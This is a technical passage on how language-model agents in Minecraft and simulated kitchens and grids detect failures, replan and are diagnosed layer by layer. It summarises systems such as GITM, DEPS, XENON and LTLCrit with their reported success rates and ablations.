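Hidden states keep the planner and controller separate and can carry more information than a sentence, but they make the planner harder to replace and its instructions harder to inspect. Only a controller trained with a given planner can use its hidden states, so a new planner would require new training. TaskFrame's planner still writes its plan in words, but a person who reads "attack the cow" in the plan can't be sure that the hidden states gave the controller the same instruction.

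## Feedback, checking and replanning

Scripts, programs and learned controllers all sometimes fail, so an agent has to notice failures and respond to them. It needs to check separately whether an action ran, whether it had the intended effect, and whether that effect serves the goal, because an action can pass one of these checks and fail the next.

| Question | Evidence | Example of a "no" |
|---|---|---|
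| Did the action run? | The routine's error message | `craft` stops because the agent has no crafting table |
| Did it have its effect? | The game's state before and after | Iron ore breaks under a wooden pickaxe and drops nothing |
| Does the effect serve the goal? | The rest of the plan, or the player | The agent makes a pickaxe from the ingots it needed for a bucket |

An error message shows only whether the action ran. To detect a missing effect, the agent has to compare the game state before and after the action. DEPS does this with a success detector, a program that monitors the inventory for the item named in the current sub-goal. Voyager uses a language model to judge success, and TaskFrame has no stop signal. The hardest thing to check is whether an effect serves the goal, because that depends on steps the agent hasn't taken yet and sometimes on what the player meant.

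### How GITM replans

GITM's software runs the planner's list one action at a time. After each action, it updates a description of the agent's inventory, biome and depth, and records whether the action succeeded, why it failed if it didn't, and what changed in the inventory. When an action fails, the software skips the rest of the list and sends this information to the language model, which has to explain the failure and write a new list starting from the failed action. Zhu and colleagues allowed 30 queries per sub-goal in their tests on the diamond task and counted the attempt as a failure after that.

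Suppose the agent is tunnelling towards iron ore when its stone pickaxe wears out. The `mine` action fails because the tool is missing. If the agent has a crafting table, two sticks and some cobblestone from the tunnel, the new list can have just two steps, crafting a stone pickaxe and mining the ore. If it has no sticks or wood, the list has to begin with a trip to the surface.

Starting from the failed action saves time, but it assumes that the results of earlier actions still hold. If the agent falls into a cave on its way to the ore, the ore may no longer be in sight. The new list should then begin with `explore`, even though `explore` already succeeded. The planner can infer this from the updated state, but the instruction to start from the failed action makes it less likely to do so.

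Zhu and colleagues tested this feedback by running the agent in 40 games with it and 40 without. With feedback, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 8 games instead of 1 and found a diamond in 2 instead of none. Adding recipes and wiki text helped more, probably because an error message can show that an item is missing without explaining how to get it.

### Explaining the failure in DEPS

DEPS adds a diagnosis between the failure and the new plan. A program called the descriptor turns the game's data into a short text listing which steps succeeded, which one failed and what the agent is carrying. A language model, the explainer, then explains why the step failed. The planner receives the description, the explanation and the earlier conversation, and writes a new plan.

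The explainer's prompt contains worked examples. In one, the agent tries `mine({'iron_ore':1}, null)` with no tool (`null`) and an empty inventory. The sample explanation is that mining iron ore requires a stone pickaxe, so the agent needs to craft one first. In the next example, crafting the stone pickaxe fails because the agent has no cobblestone or sticks. The explanations give the planner the new sub-goal it needs after a failure.

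Wang and colleagues, who built DEPS, measured the benefit of this stage in ALFWorld, the text simulation of household chores. They ran ten tasks five times each. A planner that never revised its plan succeeded in 10% of runs. Replanning after failures raised this to 52%, and adding descriptions and explanations raised it to 76%.

In Minecraft, they varied how many times the planner could revise its plan. The table shows success rates for four groups of tasks.

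| Tasks | No revision | 1 | 3 | 5 | No fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic wooden items | 28.6% | 50.6% | 68.1% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| Cooked meat, beds and similar | 15.1% | 20.1% | 40.3% | 40.8% | 62.4% |
| Iron items such as hoppers | 0.6% | 2.3% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 12.6% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Results on simple tasks stopped improving after five revisions, while results on harder ones were still improving. Even when the number of revisions wasn't capped, the conversation exceeded the input limit of the language model, Codex, after seven or eight rounds.

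A dialogue that Wang and colleagues published for the diamond task shows how an agent uses up so many rounds. It contains seven failures:

1. Crafting a stone pickaxe fails because the agent has two cobblestone and needs three.
2. Mining a diamond with the stone pickaxe fails because it requires an iron one.
3. Smelting iron fails because the agent has no furnace.
4. Crafting a furnace fails because the agent has six cobblestone and needs eight.
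5. Crafting the furnace fails again because the plan doesn't name the crafting table as the tool.
6. Crafting an iron pickaxe fails because the agent has one ingot and needs three.
7. Crafting the iron pickaxe fails again because the agent has no sticks.

The explainer got the fifth failure partly wrong. It wrote that the agent had no crafting table, although the inventory included one. The repair still worked because the planner added the missing tool to the plan.

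The sixth failure was avoidable. After the second failure, the planner wrote a plan that mined one iron ore, smelted one ingot and then used three. It rewrote the plan three more times without correcting this, because each rewrite dealt only with the latest error. A program that added up the quantities before the agent acted would have caught the mistake.

### What a retry is worth

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each of which succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them succeed is

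0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If the agent can try each step a second time, and the second attempt is independent of the first, a step fails only when both attempts fail. That happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, so the chance of completing the plan is

0.9975²⁰ ≈ 0.95.

One retry per step therefore raises the plan's chance of success from 36% to 95%. Retrying helps when a step fails through bad luck, such as a cow wandering off or a piece of ore falling into lava, but not when the cause of the failure is still there on the second attempt. For example, an agent without a pickaxe won't get any iron ore no matter how many times it hits the block.

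Suppose half of all first failures have a lasting cause that a retry can't fix. With one retry, a step then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.95 ≈ 0.974, and the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.59. Unlimited retries would raise the plan's probability of success only to 0.60, because nearly all the remaining failures have lasting causes.

Retries also use up game time. The controller in DEPS mined one iron ore in 40% of attempts lasting up to 3,000 steps. If attempts were independent, at least one of two would succeed 64% of the time, but the two could take 6,000 of the 12,000 steps allowed for the diamond task. The attempts may not be independent, since an agent that found no ore begins its next search in the same barren area.

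### Planners that repeat their mistakes

A new plan can repeat the failed plan's mistakes, because the same language model writes both from the same beliefs. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model's task was to get an iron nugget, which players craft from an iron ingot. The model first answered that a nugget requires iron ore and a crafting table. After this failed, it received a record of the attempt, an inventory that included two ingots, and the correct requirements for three similar items. It gave the same answer again.

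The model also had to choose whether to mine, craft or smelt the nugget. It chose mining, which failed. Asked to analyse the failure, it wrote that the agent had no iron ore, although the inventory listed two. This false explanation led it to choose mining again. A larger model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but it could still repeat one when an item was unfamiliar or the game's rules had changed.

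### Repairs that last beyond one attempt

GITM's plan memory merges action lists that worked into a reference plan, so successful repairs carry over to later games. Zhu and colleagues filled the memory by having the agent practise each sub-goal separately, with the required materials and tools already in its inventory. The memory raised success on the diamond task from 35% to 47.5% after the first 5,000 steps of learning.

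This memory stores only successes. If the planner tries to get iron nuggets by mining them, it never succeeds, so nothing is stored and the next attempt starts from the same mistake.

XENON, the agent that Lee and colleagues built, also learns from failures. It receives only a yes or no for each sub-goal, and a program, not the language model, decides what to conclude. For each item, the program counts how often mining, crafting and smelting have succeeded (S) and failed (F). It rules out an action when

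F ≥ S + 2.

If mining an iron nugget fails twice, the program removes mining from the options it gives the language model. It waits for a second failure because the controller sometimes fails at a valid action.

If the program rules out all three actions, it concludes that the agent is missing materials or tools. It then deletes the item's entry in the dependency graph and guesses the requirements again from similar items the agent has already obtained. For an iron nugget, these might include an iron pickaxe, which requires ingots, sticks and a crafting table. The agent gathers two of each required item after the first revision, four after the second, and so on. The program also clears the failure counts, since crafting may work once the agent has an ingot. When the agent gets the nugget, the program replaces the guess with the materials the agent actually used.

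After more than three revisions, the program treats the item as possibly nonexistent and removes it from the requirements of everything that depends on it, so that a made-up item can't block real ones. In case the item is real but hard to get, the program sets the item's own requirements to eight of every material the agent has used in crafting.

Lee and colleagues tested this in a text version of Minecraft where every valid action works. They measured the share of 67 goal items for which the agent had learned the correct requirements. In one setting, they also changed the game's rules so that some of the model's knowledge of Minecraft was wrong.

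| Who corrects the requirements | Who corrects the actions | Normal rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| XENON's program | XENON's program | 97% | 97% |
| XENON's program | The language model | 93% | 12% |
| The language model | XENON's program | 57% | 29% |
| Nobody | Nobody | 46% | 11% |

The language model corrected its choice of actions well under normal rules, where its knowledge was mostly right, but failed when the rules contradicted what it had learned in training. The program did equally well in both settings. On a text-based cooking task outside Minecraft, XENON succeeded in 100% of attempts, compared with 75% for an agent whose model corrected itself and 9% for one that made no corrections.

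In ordinary play, XENON also depends on its controller. It learned about 90% of the requirements with Mineflayer scripts, but only about 60% with STEVE-1, the learned controller. Gathering many materials at once was too hard for STEVE-1, so XENON learned none of the requirements for items that use redstone, a mineral for building circuits. In worlds where ores were made easier to find, it therefore never made a redstone item with the learned graph, but it succeeded in 75% of attempts with the correct one. Averaged over all item groups, its success rate was 54% with the learned graph and 79% with the correct one.

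A weak controller can also lead XENON to wrong conclusions. If STEVE-1 twice fails to find iron ore, the program rules out mining it, although mining is the right action. A larger margin would prevent some of these errors, but the agent would spend more time on actions that never work.

### Checking rules before acting

An agent can avoid some failures entirely by checking each action before running it. LTLCrit, the system that Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LTLCrit*, describe, does this with rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold over time. A typical rule is

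G(has_wooden_pickaxe → X(¬craft_wooden_pickaxe)).

G means "always", X means "at the next step", and ¬ means "not", so the rule forbids crafting a wooden pickaxe whenever the agent already has one. Software turns the rules into an automaton, a simple machine that can test an action against all of them. If an action breaks a rule, the agent doesn't run it, and the planner has to choose again.

Some rules are written by hand, and a second language model, the critic, writes the others by reviewing finished runs. When the game returns an error, for example because the agent tried to mine a diamond without an iron pickaxe, the critic can turn it into a permanent rule. The critic can also forbid actions that wasted time. The condition in each new rule must have been true at least once in a recorded run, which stops the critic from inventing situations. If the rules ever forbid every action, the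 agent falls back on a small set of handwritten ones, and the critic later loosens the other rules.

Gokhale and colleagues tested two planners, SayCan and Inner Monologue, on the diamond task, with five runs each. SayCan, the method from the kitchen robot, combines an action's usefulness with its chance of success. Inner Monologue writes a thought before each action and reads the result afterwards.

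| Planner | Runs that reached a diamond | Average actions needed |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan | 0 of 5 | None succeeded |
| SayCan with LTLCrit | 5 of 5 | 45.4 |
| Inner Monologue | 4 of 5 | 45.5 |
| Inner Monologue with LTLCrit | 5 of 5 | 35.8 |

Inner Monologue's extra successes could be due to chance, but the change for SayCan is too large for that. Without the rules, SayCan kept choosing to explore, because exploring for diamonds sounds close to the goal of getting one. The critic blocked this until the agent had the right tools. For Inner Monologue, the share of actions that failed fell from 23% to 4.5%, and the rules blocked 15% of its proposed actions. The critic had learned its rules from earlier runs of the same task, so the results don't show how well the rules would work for a different goal.

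The rules can only refer to facts the designers chose to represent. Gokhale and colleagues gave the system one yes-or-no variable for whether the agent has fuel, but none for the type of fuel. The planner often picked a fuel the agent didn't have, and no rule could prevent this.

A rule that seems sensible in one situation can also be harmful in another. Forbidding a second wooden pickaxe saves time, but the same rule for iron pickaxes would stop the agent from carrying a spare on a long search for diamonds. The automaton guarantees that the agent follows the rules, whether or not they are good. The critic also needs several complete runs to find useful rules. When Gokhale and colleagues ran it during play, it tended to forbid too much.

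### Plans that run cleanly to the wrong end

Some mistakes produce no error and break no rule. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) calls these latent failures and measures them in a simulated kitchen. If a cook slices raw chicken and then chops salad vegetables on the same unwashed board, every action succeeds, but the salad is contaminated. Some latent failures, such as forgetting to salt a soup, are reversible, but others, including the contaminated salad, are not.

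Lu and colleagues gave six language models 100 recipes, which took an average of about 27 actions each. Their software ran each plan step by step and recorded every action whose preconditions didn't hold. It also tracked less visible changes, such as bacteria spreading from the board to the food, and checked the final state for problems such as a stove left on. Between 29% and 56% of plans contained at least one latent failure, depending on the model, and between 20% and 45% contained an irreversible one. No model produced error-free plans for more than 17% of the recipes.

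They also compared planning methods, all with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. These are the average numbers of failures per plan:

| Method | Failures that blocked an action | Latent failures | Plans without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the whole plan at once | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
| Getting feedback after every step | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |
| Predicting and checking each step, with no feedback | 0.47 | 0.34 | 54% |

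Feedback almost eliminated blocked actions but led to more latent failures. A contaminated board gives no error message, so the model had no feedback to act on. Lu and colleagues suggest that the extra actions from replanning also created more chances for unnoticed errors.

The best method prompted the model to predict how each action would change the kitchen, look for hazards, and revise the action if it found one. Lu and colleagues tested the parts of this prompt separately. Tracking the state without looking for hazards cut blocked actions to 0.69 per plan but left latent failures at 1.13. The model could track the kitchen accurately without checking whether the food was safe. Looking for hazards without tracking the state cut latent failures to 0.55.

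The rates depend on the kitchen's rules and don't carry over to Minecraft, but Minecraft plans can fail in the same way. For example, an agent can use all its wood before going underground, which causes no error until its pickaxe breaks. An inventory check wouldn't catch the mistake at the time, because the agent has every item the plan requires. To catch it in advance, the planner has to consider what each action will make harder later.

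### A world that changes while the model thinks

Feedback can also arrive too late. GITM's planner receives no feedback until an action ends, and a single `explore` action can last more than eight minutes. If a zombie attacks during that time, the planner can't respond. Even when the model starts responding immediately, the game may change before it finishes. If it plans to attack a cow two metres away, the cow may be behind a hill by the time the plan arrives.

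The game can change while the model is planning, so researchers often pause it until the plan is ready. Pausing roughly halved deaths in Xie and colleagues' tests, but a player on a shared server can't pause the game. A defence that takes less computation is to recheck an action's preconditions against the current state just before running it. If the target cow has gone, the agent can look for another without calling the planner.

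The model can also plan the next action while the character carries out the current one, based on the result it expects. Suppose a task has 20 actions of 15 seconds each, and the model takes 10 seconds to plan each one. Alternating between planning and acting takes 20 × (15 + 10) = 500 seconds. Planning ahead takes 10 seconds for the first plan and 300 for the actions, plus another 10 whenever an action fails and the model has to discard the next plan. If 23% of actions fail, as with Inner Monologue before LTLCrit, the total is about 350 seconds.

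The saving depends on noticing failures. If an action appears to succeed but has no effect, the agent moves on to a step that depends on that effect, and planning ahead can build more steps on the mistake before anyone checks. The saving is also smaller when actions are short, because the character has to wait whenever planning takes longer than the action.

Long actions leave more time to plan, but they make it more important that the agent can stop midway and has a rule for when to do so. If it replans whenever a new animal comes into view, it may never finish anything, and if it waits for the action to fail, it may die first. In XENON, when a sub-goal stalls, for example because the character is stuck in deep water, a language model describes the screen and decides whether to switch temporarily to another sub-goal, such as getting out of the water. This would miss an agent walking steadily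 towards lava, because it is still making progress. Catching that would require a faster check in the layer that moves the character.

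## Finding out which layer failed

Suppose two agents each get a diamond in 10% of games. The first always has a correct plan, but its controller rarely finds iron. The second moves well but keeps leaving the furnace out of its plans. The first needs a better controller and the second a better planner, but you can't tell that from their success rates. To tell such agents apart, researchers replace a layer with a perfect one, remove parts of the system, label failed runs by cause, or change the size of the model.

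### Replacing a layer with a perfect one

If a perfect controller carries out the plan, any failure that remains must come from the planner. Wang and colleagues, who built DEPS, tested the Inner Monologue planner this way in Minecraft, on ALFWorld's household chores, and with a simulated robot arm that rearranges objects on a table. In each environment they used both a learned controller and an oracle that carries out sub-goals without error. Even with the oracle, the planner succeeded far less often in Minecraft than in the other two environments. Its Minecraft success rate fell further with the learned controller, so both layers contributed to the failures.

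In the paper's main tests, which had no oracle, Inner Monologue averaged 22% on the Minecraft tasks, 30% on ten household chores and 56% on five table tasks. Wang and colleagues also ran DEPS in MC-TextWorld, a text version of Minecraft that keeps only the recipes and mining rules and so needs no controller. The DEPS results therefore separate planning failures from controller failures more precisely.

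| Tasks | Text world, no controller | MineDojo, learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Basic wooden items | 100.0% | 79.8% |
| Cooked meat, beds and similar | 80.0% | 62.4% |
| Coal, torches and stone items | 56.3% | 53.3% |
| Iron items such as hoppers | 69.6% | 12.6% |
| Diamond | 50.0% | 0.6% |

The controller barely reduced the agent's success on coal and stone items, so most failures on those items probably came from the plans. On iron items, the controller reduced success far more than the planner did. On the diamond task, the planner failed half the time with no controller involved, and adding the learned controller eliminated nearly all the remaining successes.

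If the two layers fail independently, the overall success rate is the product of their individual rates. With a planner that is right 50% of the time and an overall rate of 0.59%, the controller would complete a workable diamond plan about 1.2% of the time. A perfect planner would raise overall success only to 1.2%, while a perfect controller would raise it to 50%. This estimate fits the finding by Lee and colleagues that their learned controller obtained no diamond items even with correct plans.

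The DEPS controller's success at single skills points the same way. It mined three iron ore in 16% of attempts and a diamond, with an iron pickaxe, in 35%. It smelted successfully in 80% of attempts and crafted at a table in 90%. A diamond run needs four crafts at a table, for three pickaxes and a furnace. With one attempt at everything, the chance of success is

0.16 × 0.35 × 0.80 × 0.90⁴ ≈ 0.03,

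even before counting the trees. Retries would raise this figure and the time limit would lower it, since the 35% for diamonds comes from attempts lasting up to 12,000 steps, as long as the whole game.

But besides the controller, the text world also removes monsters and searching in the dark, and it uses a newer version of Minecraft with somewhat different items and rules. Planning is also easier when the planner never has to recover from interruptions such as a fall into a cave. Part of the gap between 50% and 0.6% may therefore come from planning under worse conditions.

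### Removing parts of the system

Zhu and colleagues tested GITM in the opposite direction, starting with a bare planner and adding one aid at a time. Each version played 40 ten-minute games.

| Version | Wooden pickaxe | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aids | 32.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Goal decomposition | 90.0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Decomposition and feedback | 95.0% | 77.5% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
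| The same, with recipes and wiki text | 100.0% | 100.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| The same, with memory | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.0% | 67.5% |

Goal decomposition greatly improved the stone pickaxe success rate, but the diamond rate doesn't reflect this because other faults stopped the agent before it could get a diamond. The diamond rates are also imprecise. Zero successes in 40 games is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, so the increase from 0% to 5%, which is two games, could be chance.

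The earlier milestones also show where runs stopped. In the full version, 38 of 40 games reached an iron pickaxe and 27 reached a diamond, so 11 of the 13 failures came after the pickaxe. The cause could have been a long search, lava, a broken pickaxe or running out of time, but the table doesn't show which.

Memory raised the diamond rate mostly by helping more games reach an iron pickaxe. Without memory, 23 games reached an iron pickaxe, and 14 of those (61%) went on to a diamond. If memory had raised the share of games reaching an iron pickaxe to 95% and left later progress unchanged, the diamond rate would have been 0.95 × 0.61 = 58%. That accounts for about 23 of the 32.5 percentage points that memory added.

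How much an aid appears to help also depends on the order in which researchers add it. Zhu and colleagues added memory last and never tested it without the recipes and wiki text. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the order can matter. Its household agent first explores a room and records the objects it needs, then plans from that record. The planner can use a constraint that blocks any action whose preconditions don't hold, and a search that compares many possible plans. The researchers tested every combination of these two aids in ALFWorld with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, always starting from the same record of the room.

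| Planner | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Neither aid | 15.4% |
| Constraint only | 32.3% |
| Search only | 29.2% |
| Both | 95.5% |

A researcher who added the search first would credit it with 14 points, and one who added it second would credit it with 63.

GITM's experiment has two other limitations. The query limit applied to each sub-goal, so splitting the goal into many sub-goals presumably also gave the planner many more queries. All five versions used the same hand-written scripts in a game where blocks break quickly, so the experiment measures what helps a planner when execution is easy and does not measure how much the scripts contributed.

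### Whether language planning beat learned control

GITM and VPT played under very different conditions, but Zhu and colleagues compare GITM's 67.5% with VPT's 20% and describe the difference as evidence that reinforcement learning is inefficient and hard to extend.

| | GITM | VPT |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Simulated lidar, nearby blocks, inventory and position, all as data | The game's picture |
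| Actions | Scripts, with crafting in one call | Keys and mouse, with crafting in menus |
| Breaking blocks | Much faster than normal | Normal speed |
| Runs that found a diamond | 67.5% | 20% |

Zhu and colleagues also list a 10-minute time limit for GITM and a 20-minute limit for VPT, which would make GITM's result more impressive. However, Baker and colleagues report that VPT's reinforcement learning used 10-minute attempts, so the limits may have been the same.

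The other rows of the comparison need similar care. Zhu and colleagues give DreamerV3 a diamond rate of 0.01%, and Wang and colleagues give it 2%, while Hafner and colleagues, who developed it, report 0.4%. The papers may be citing different versions or measures, but a reader who sees only one of them can't tell.

The DEPS row is the most informative. Like GITM, DEPS has a language-model planner and played for ten minutes in the same simulator, but it used a learned controller, and its 0.6% is far behind VPT. Language planning alone therefore doesn't explain GITM's lead. That lead must depend heavily on how GITM executes its plans, although its planner also had aids that DEPS lacked.

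Zhu and colleagues write that VPT rivals GITM at obtaining the iron tool, so VPT got through the long chain of wood, stone, furnace and iron without a planner. GITM does better afterwards, when the agent has to dig for diamonds it can't see. Knowing that diamonds are most common around levels 10 to 12 helps at this stage, and GITM got this knowledge as text. Fast digging and lidar help here too, so this comparison can't separate the planner's contribution from theirs.

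To test the claim fairly, researchers would have to give both agents the same inputs, controls and block-breaking speed. Tang and colleagues' matched test comes closest. Its result supports adding a planner to a learned controller, but not replacing the controller.

The claim that GITM needs fewer resources to learn has a similar weakness. Zhu and colleagues compare 6,480 days of GPU time for VPT with two days on a 32-core machine for GITM. GITM's figure excludes the training of GPT-3.5, which it uses, and the human work of writing its scripts.

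### Labelling failed runs

Another approach is to read failed runs and record what went wrong. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for two games on small grids. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. In MiniGrid, the player moves through rooms with keys, doors and objects. A planner model chose the sub-goals, and an actor model chose the moves. The study covered 350 levels, eight attempts at each, and 16 pairings of models.

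Both models also had to report what they saw in a fixed format. In Sokoban, the report gave the number of boxes, targets, and boxes already on targets, along with the contents of the four squares around the player. A program compared the two reports on the same picture and recorded a mismatch if any entry differed. In one failed run, the actor placed a box one column too far to the right. It pushed right twice when the correct moves were right and then up, and the level became impossible.

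OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol then labelled the failed runs.

| Label | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Planner and actor disagreed about the state at least once | 85.0% |
| Actor didn't pursue its sub-goal | 31.1% |
| Planning or execution too weak, without either of the above | 8.4% |

The shares add up to 124.5% because a run could have both of the first two labels. The third excludes the other two, so at least 24.5% of failures had both, and at most 6.6% had an ignored sub-goal without any disagreement. The overlap ranged across pairings from 6% when Kimi K3 played both roles to 60% when GPT-5.6-sol planned for GPT-5.5. When a run has both labels, they don't show which fault came first.

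The 85% also doesn't measure the share of failures that disagreement caused, because a single mismatch is enough to label a run, and mismatches are common in successful runs. When Claude Opus 5 played both roles, the two reports differed at 26.5% of handovers. If handovers were independent, about 95% of runs with ten handovers would contain a mismatch, yet this pair solved 86% of its levels. Estimating the effect of disagreement from labels would require comparing how often it occurs in failed and successful runs of similar length.

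Some of the disagreement between planner and actor comes from a model's inconsistency with itself. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-sol the same pictures repeatedly. Its reports differed in 35% of comparisons between planner runs, 42% between actor runs, and 46% between planner and actor. For Claude Opus 5, the corresponding figures were 26%, 29% and 50%, so its reports differed much more between roles than within either one. When GPT-5.6-sol received the grid as text, its mismatches at handovers fell from 41.6% to 2.5%, so its main problem was reading the picture.

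An ignored sub-goal is even weaker evidence of what went wrong. Switching from pictures to text lowered the share of sub-goals GPT-5.6-sol pursued from 80% to 59% but raised its success rate from 72% to 86%. An actor that sees the board correctly may do better by ignoring a poor sub-goal.

Using one model as judge adds uncertainty. The judge, GPT-5.6-sol, was also the planner in three pairings and the actor in one, so it labelled some of its own runs. There is no obvious sign of leniency, since the pairing in which it played both roles had the highest share of failures from ignored sub-goals alone. But a second judge, or people labelling a sample, could still divide the overlapping cases differently. The program's comparison of reports needs no judge, so it avoids this uncertainty.

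Li and colleagues got better evidence about causes by changing the information the models received. In Sokoban, they gave both models a correct report of the state and left everything else the same.

| Planner and actor | Mismatches, before and after | Levels solved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra | 61.9% → 7.3% | 47.2% → 84.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.5 | 48.4% → 10.4% | 67.8% → 72.2% |
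| Qwen3-VL, 32 and 8 billion parameters | 95.8% → 20.0% | 2.2% → 32.2% |

A wrong view of the board explains most of the first pair's failures. For the second pair, mismatches fell by almost as large a proportion but success barely changed, so these models must have been failing for other reasons. The small Qwen models still failed two thirds of the time with a correct report. A correct report makes the models right as well as making them agree, so the test can't show that agreement itself helps.

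In a narrower test, GPT-5.6-sol had to act on sub-goals that were impossible from the current position. It handed control back to the planner in 0.4% of cases. The rate was 94.5% when it also received relevant facts about the board, and 0.1% when it received made-up facts in the same format. An agent like this can't replan in time because it doesn't notice that its step is impossible.

Li and colleagues used the comparison to build a remedy, ConPAct, which pauses the game, shows both models the entries where they differ and lets them revise their reports and decisions. This raised success from 38.6% to 54.4% for GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra in MiniGrid, without giving the models any outside information.

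### Changing the size of the model

If a larger model makes one kind of error much less often and another almost as often, the two probably have different causes. Albinhassan and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen3.5 in ALFWorld, using its visual version. The model saw a first-person picture and named one action at a time, with at most 55 actions per task. These are the ways its 134 attempts ended:

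| Outcome | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 1.5% | 6.0% | 26.9% |
| Ended by actions the simulator couldn't carry out | 64.9% | 40.3% | 14.9% |
| Ran out of actions | 32.1% | 35.1% | 44.8% |
| Stopped too early | 1.5% | 18.7% | 13.4% |

The second row covers grounding failures, such as trying to grab an object that is out of reach. These failures fell by about three quarters, while the share of attempts that ran out of actions or stopped too early rose from 34% to 58%. Albinhassan and colleagues conclude that model size helps with grounding more than with finishing long tasks.

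The rise in the last two rows exaggerates this contrast. An attempt that ends early in a grounding failure can't run out of actions, so fixing grounding moves attempts into the later categories. Among attempts that didn't end in a grounding failure, the share that completed the task rose from 4% to 32%. Results on long tasks improved with size, but most still failed.

The table also records only how attempts ended. At least one action failed in 75% of the largest model's attempts and 74% of the smallest's, but the largest model was better at recovering. It immediately repeated the failed request in 18% of cases, compared with 72% for the smallest, and completed 26% of the tasks in which an action had failed, compared with 1%.

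For their main analysis, Albinhassan and colleagues instead assigned each failure to the earliest stage that prevented success. The choice of rule can change the diagnosis. If a Minecraft agent mistakes another block for iron ore, spends five minutes reaching it and then dies to a zombie, the run ends in death, but the earliest fault is in recognising the block. The earliest-cause rule is more useful for deciding what to fix, but it requires judging what would have happened without the earlier fault.

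If one model does everything, testing a larger one makes it hard to tell which layer was failing, because the larger model sees, plans and names actions better at the same time. The test is more informative when only one layer changes. For example, a larger planner didn't help Fan and colleagues' Crafter agent once the agent had a correct dependency graph, so the planner's size was probably no longer the limit.

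In Albinhassan and colleagues' tests, the structure of the planning process mattered more than the size of the model. The 4-billion-parameter model completed 90.3% of ALFWorld tasks when it explored first and then planned with the constraint and the search. Most of the remaining failures happened during exploration, such as overlooking a fork on a table. However, the planner received the rules for every action and a formal statement of the goal, which few games supply.

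### From grids and kitchens to Minecraft

The finding most likely to carry over is that models fail because they misread what they see, since Xie and colleagues' screenshot tests in Minecraft itself suggest the same thing. The effect of order on the credit an aid receives should carry over too, because the layers depend on one another.

These percentages won't carry over to open-world games. In Sokoban, the whole board is visible, one move always shifts the player by one square, and nothing changes while the model generates its next move. In ALFWorld, "go to the fridge" is a single action. These environments leave out most of what a Minecraft controller does, so few of their failures will come from execution. In DEPS's diamond results, by contrast, execution and its hazards account for most of the loss. Li and colleagues also tested ConPAct in Crafter, but their labels come only from Sokoban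 and MiniGrid.

The perfect-layer test is harder to run in an open world. In Sokoban, a correct report of the state contains only what the player can already see. In Minecraft, a full report would include the diamond behind the wall, so the agent would no longer need to explore. Its success rate would rise even if it had been reading the screen perfectly, which would make search failures look like perception failures. To avoid this, the report would have to cover only blocks the agent has evidence for, like the record Yi and colleagues keep in EviCraft's restricted setting.
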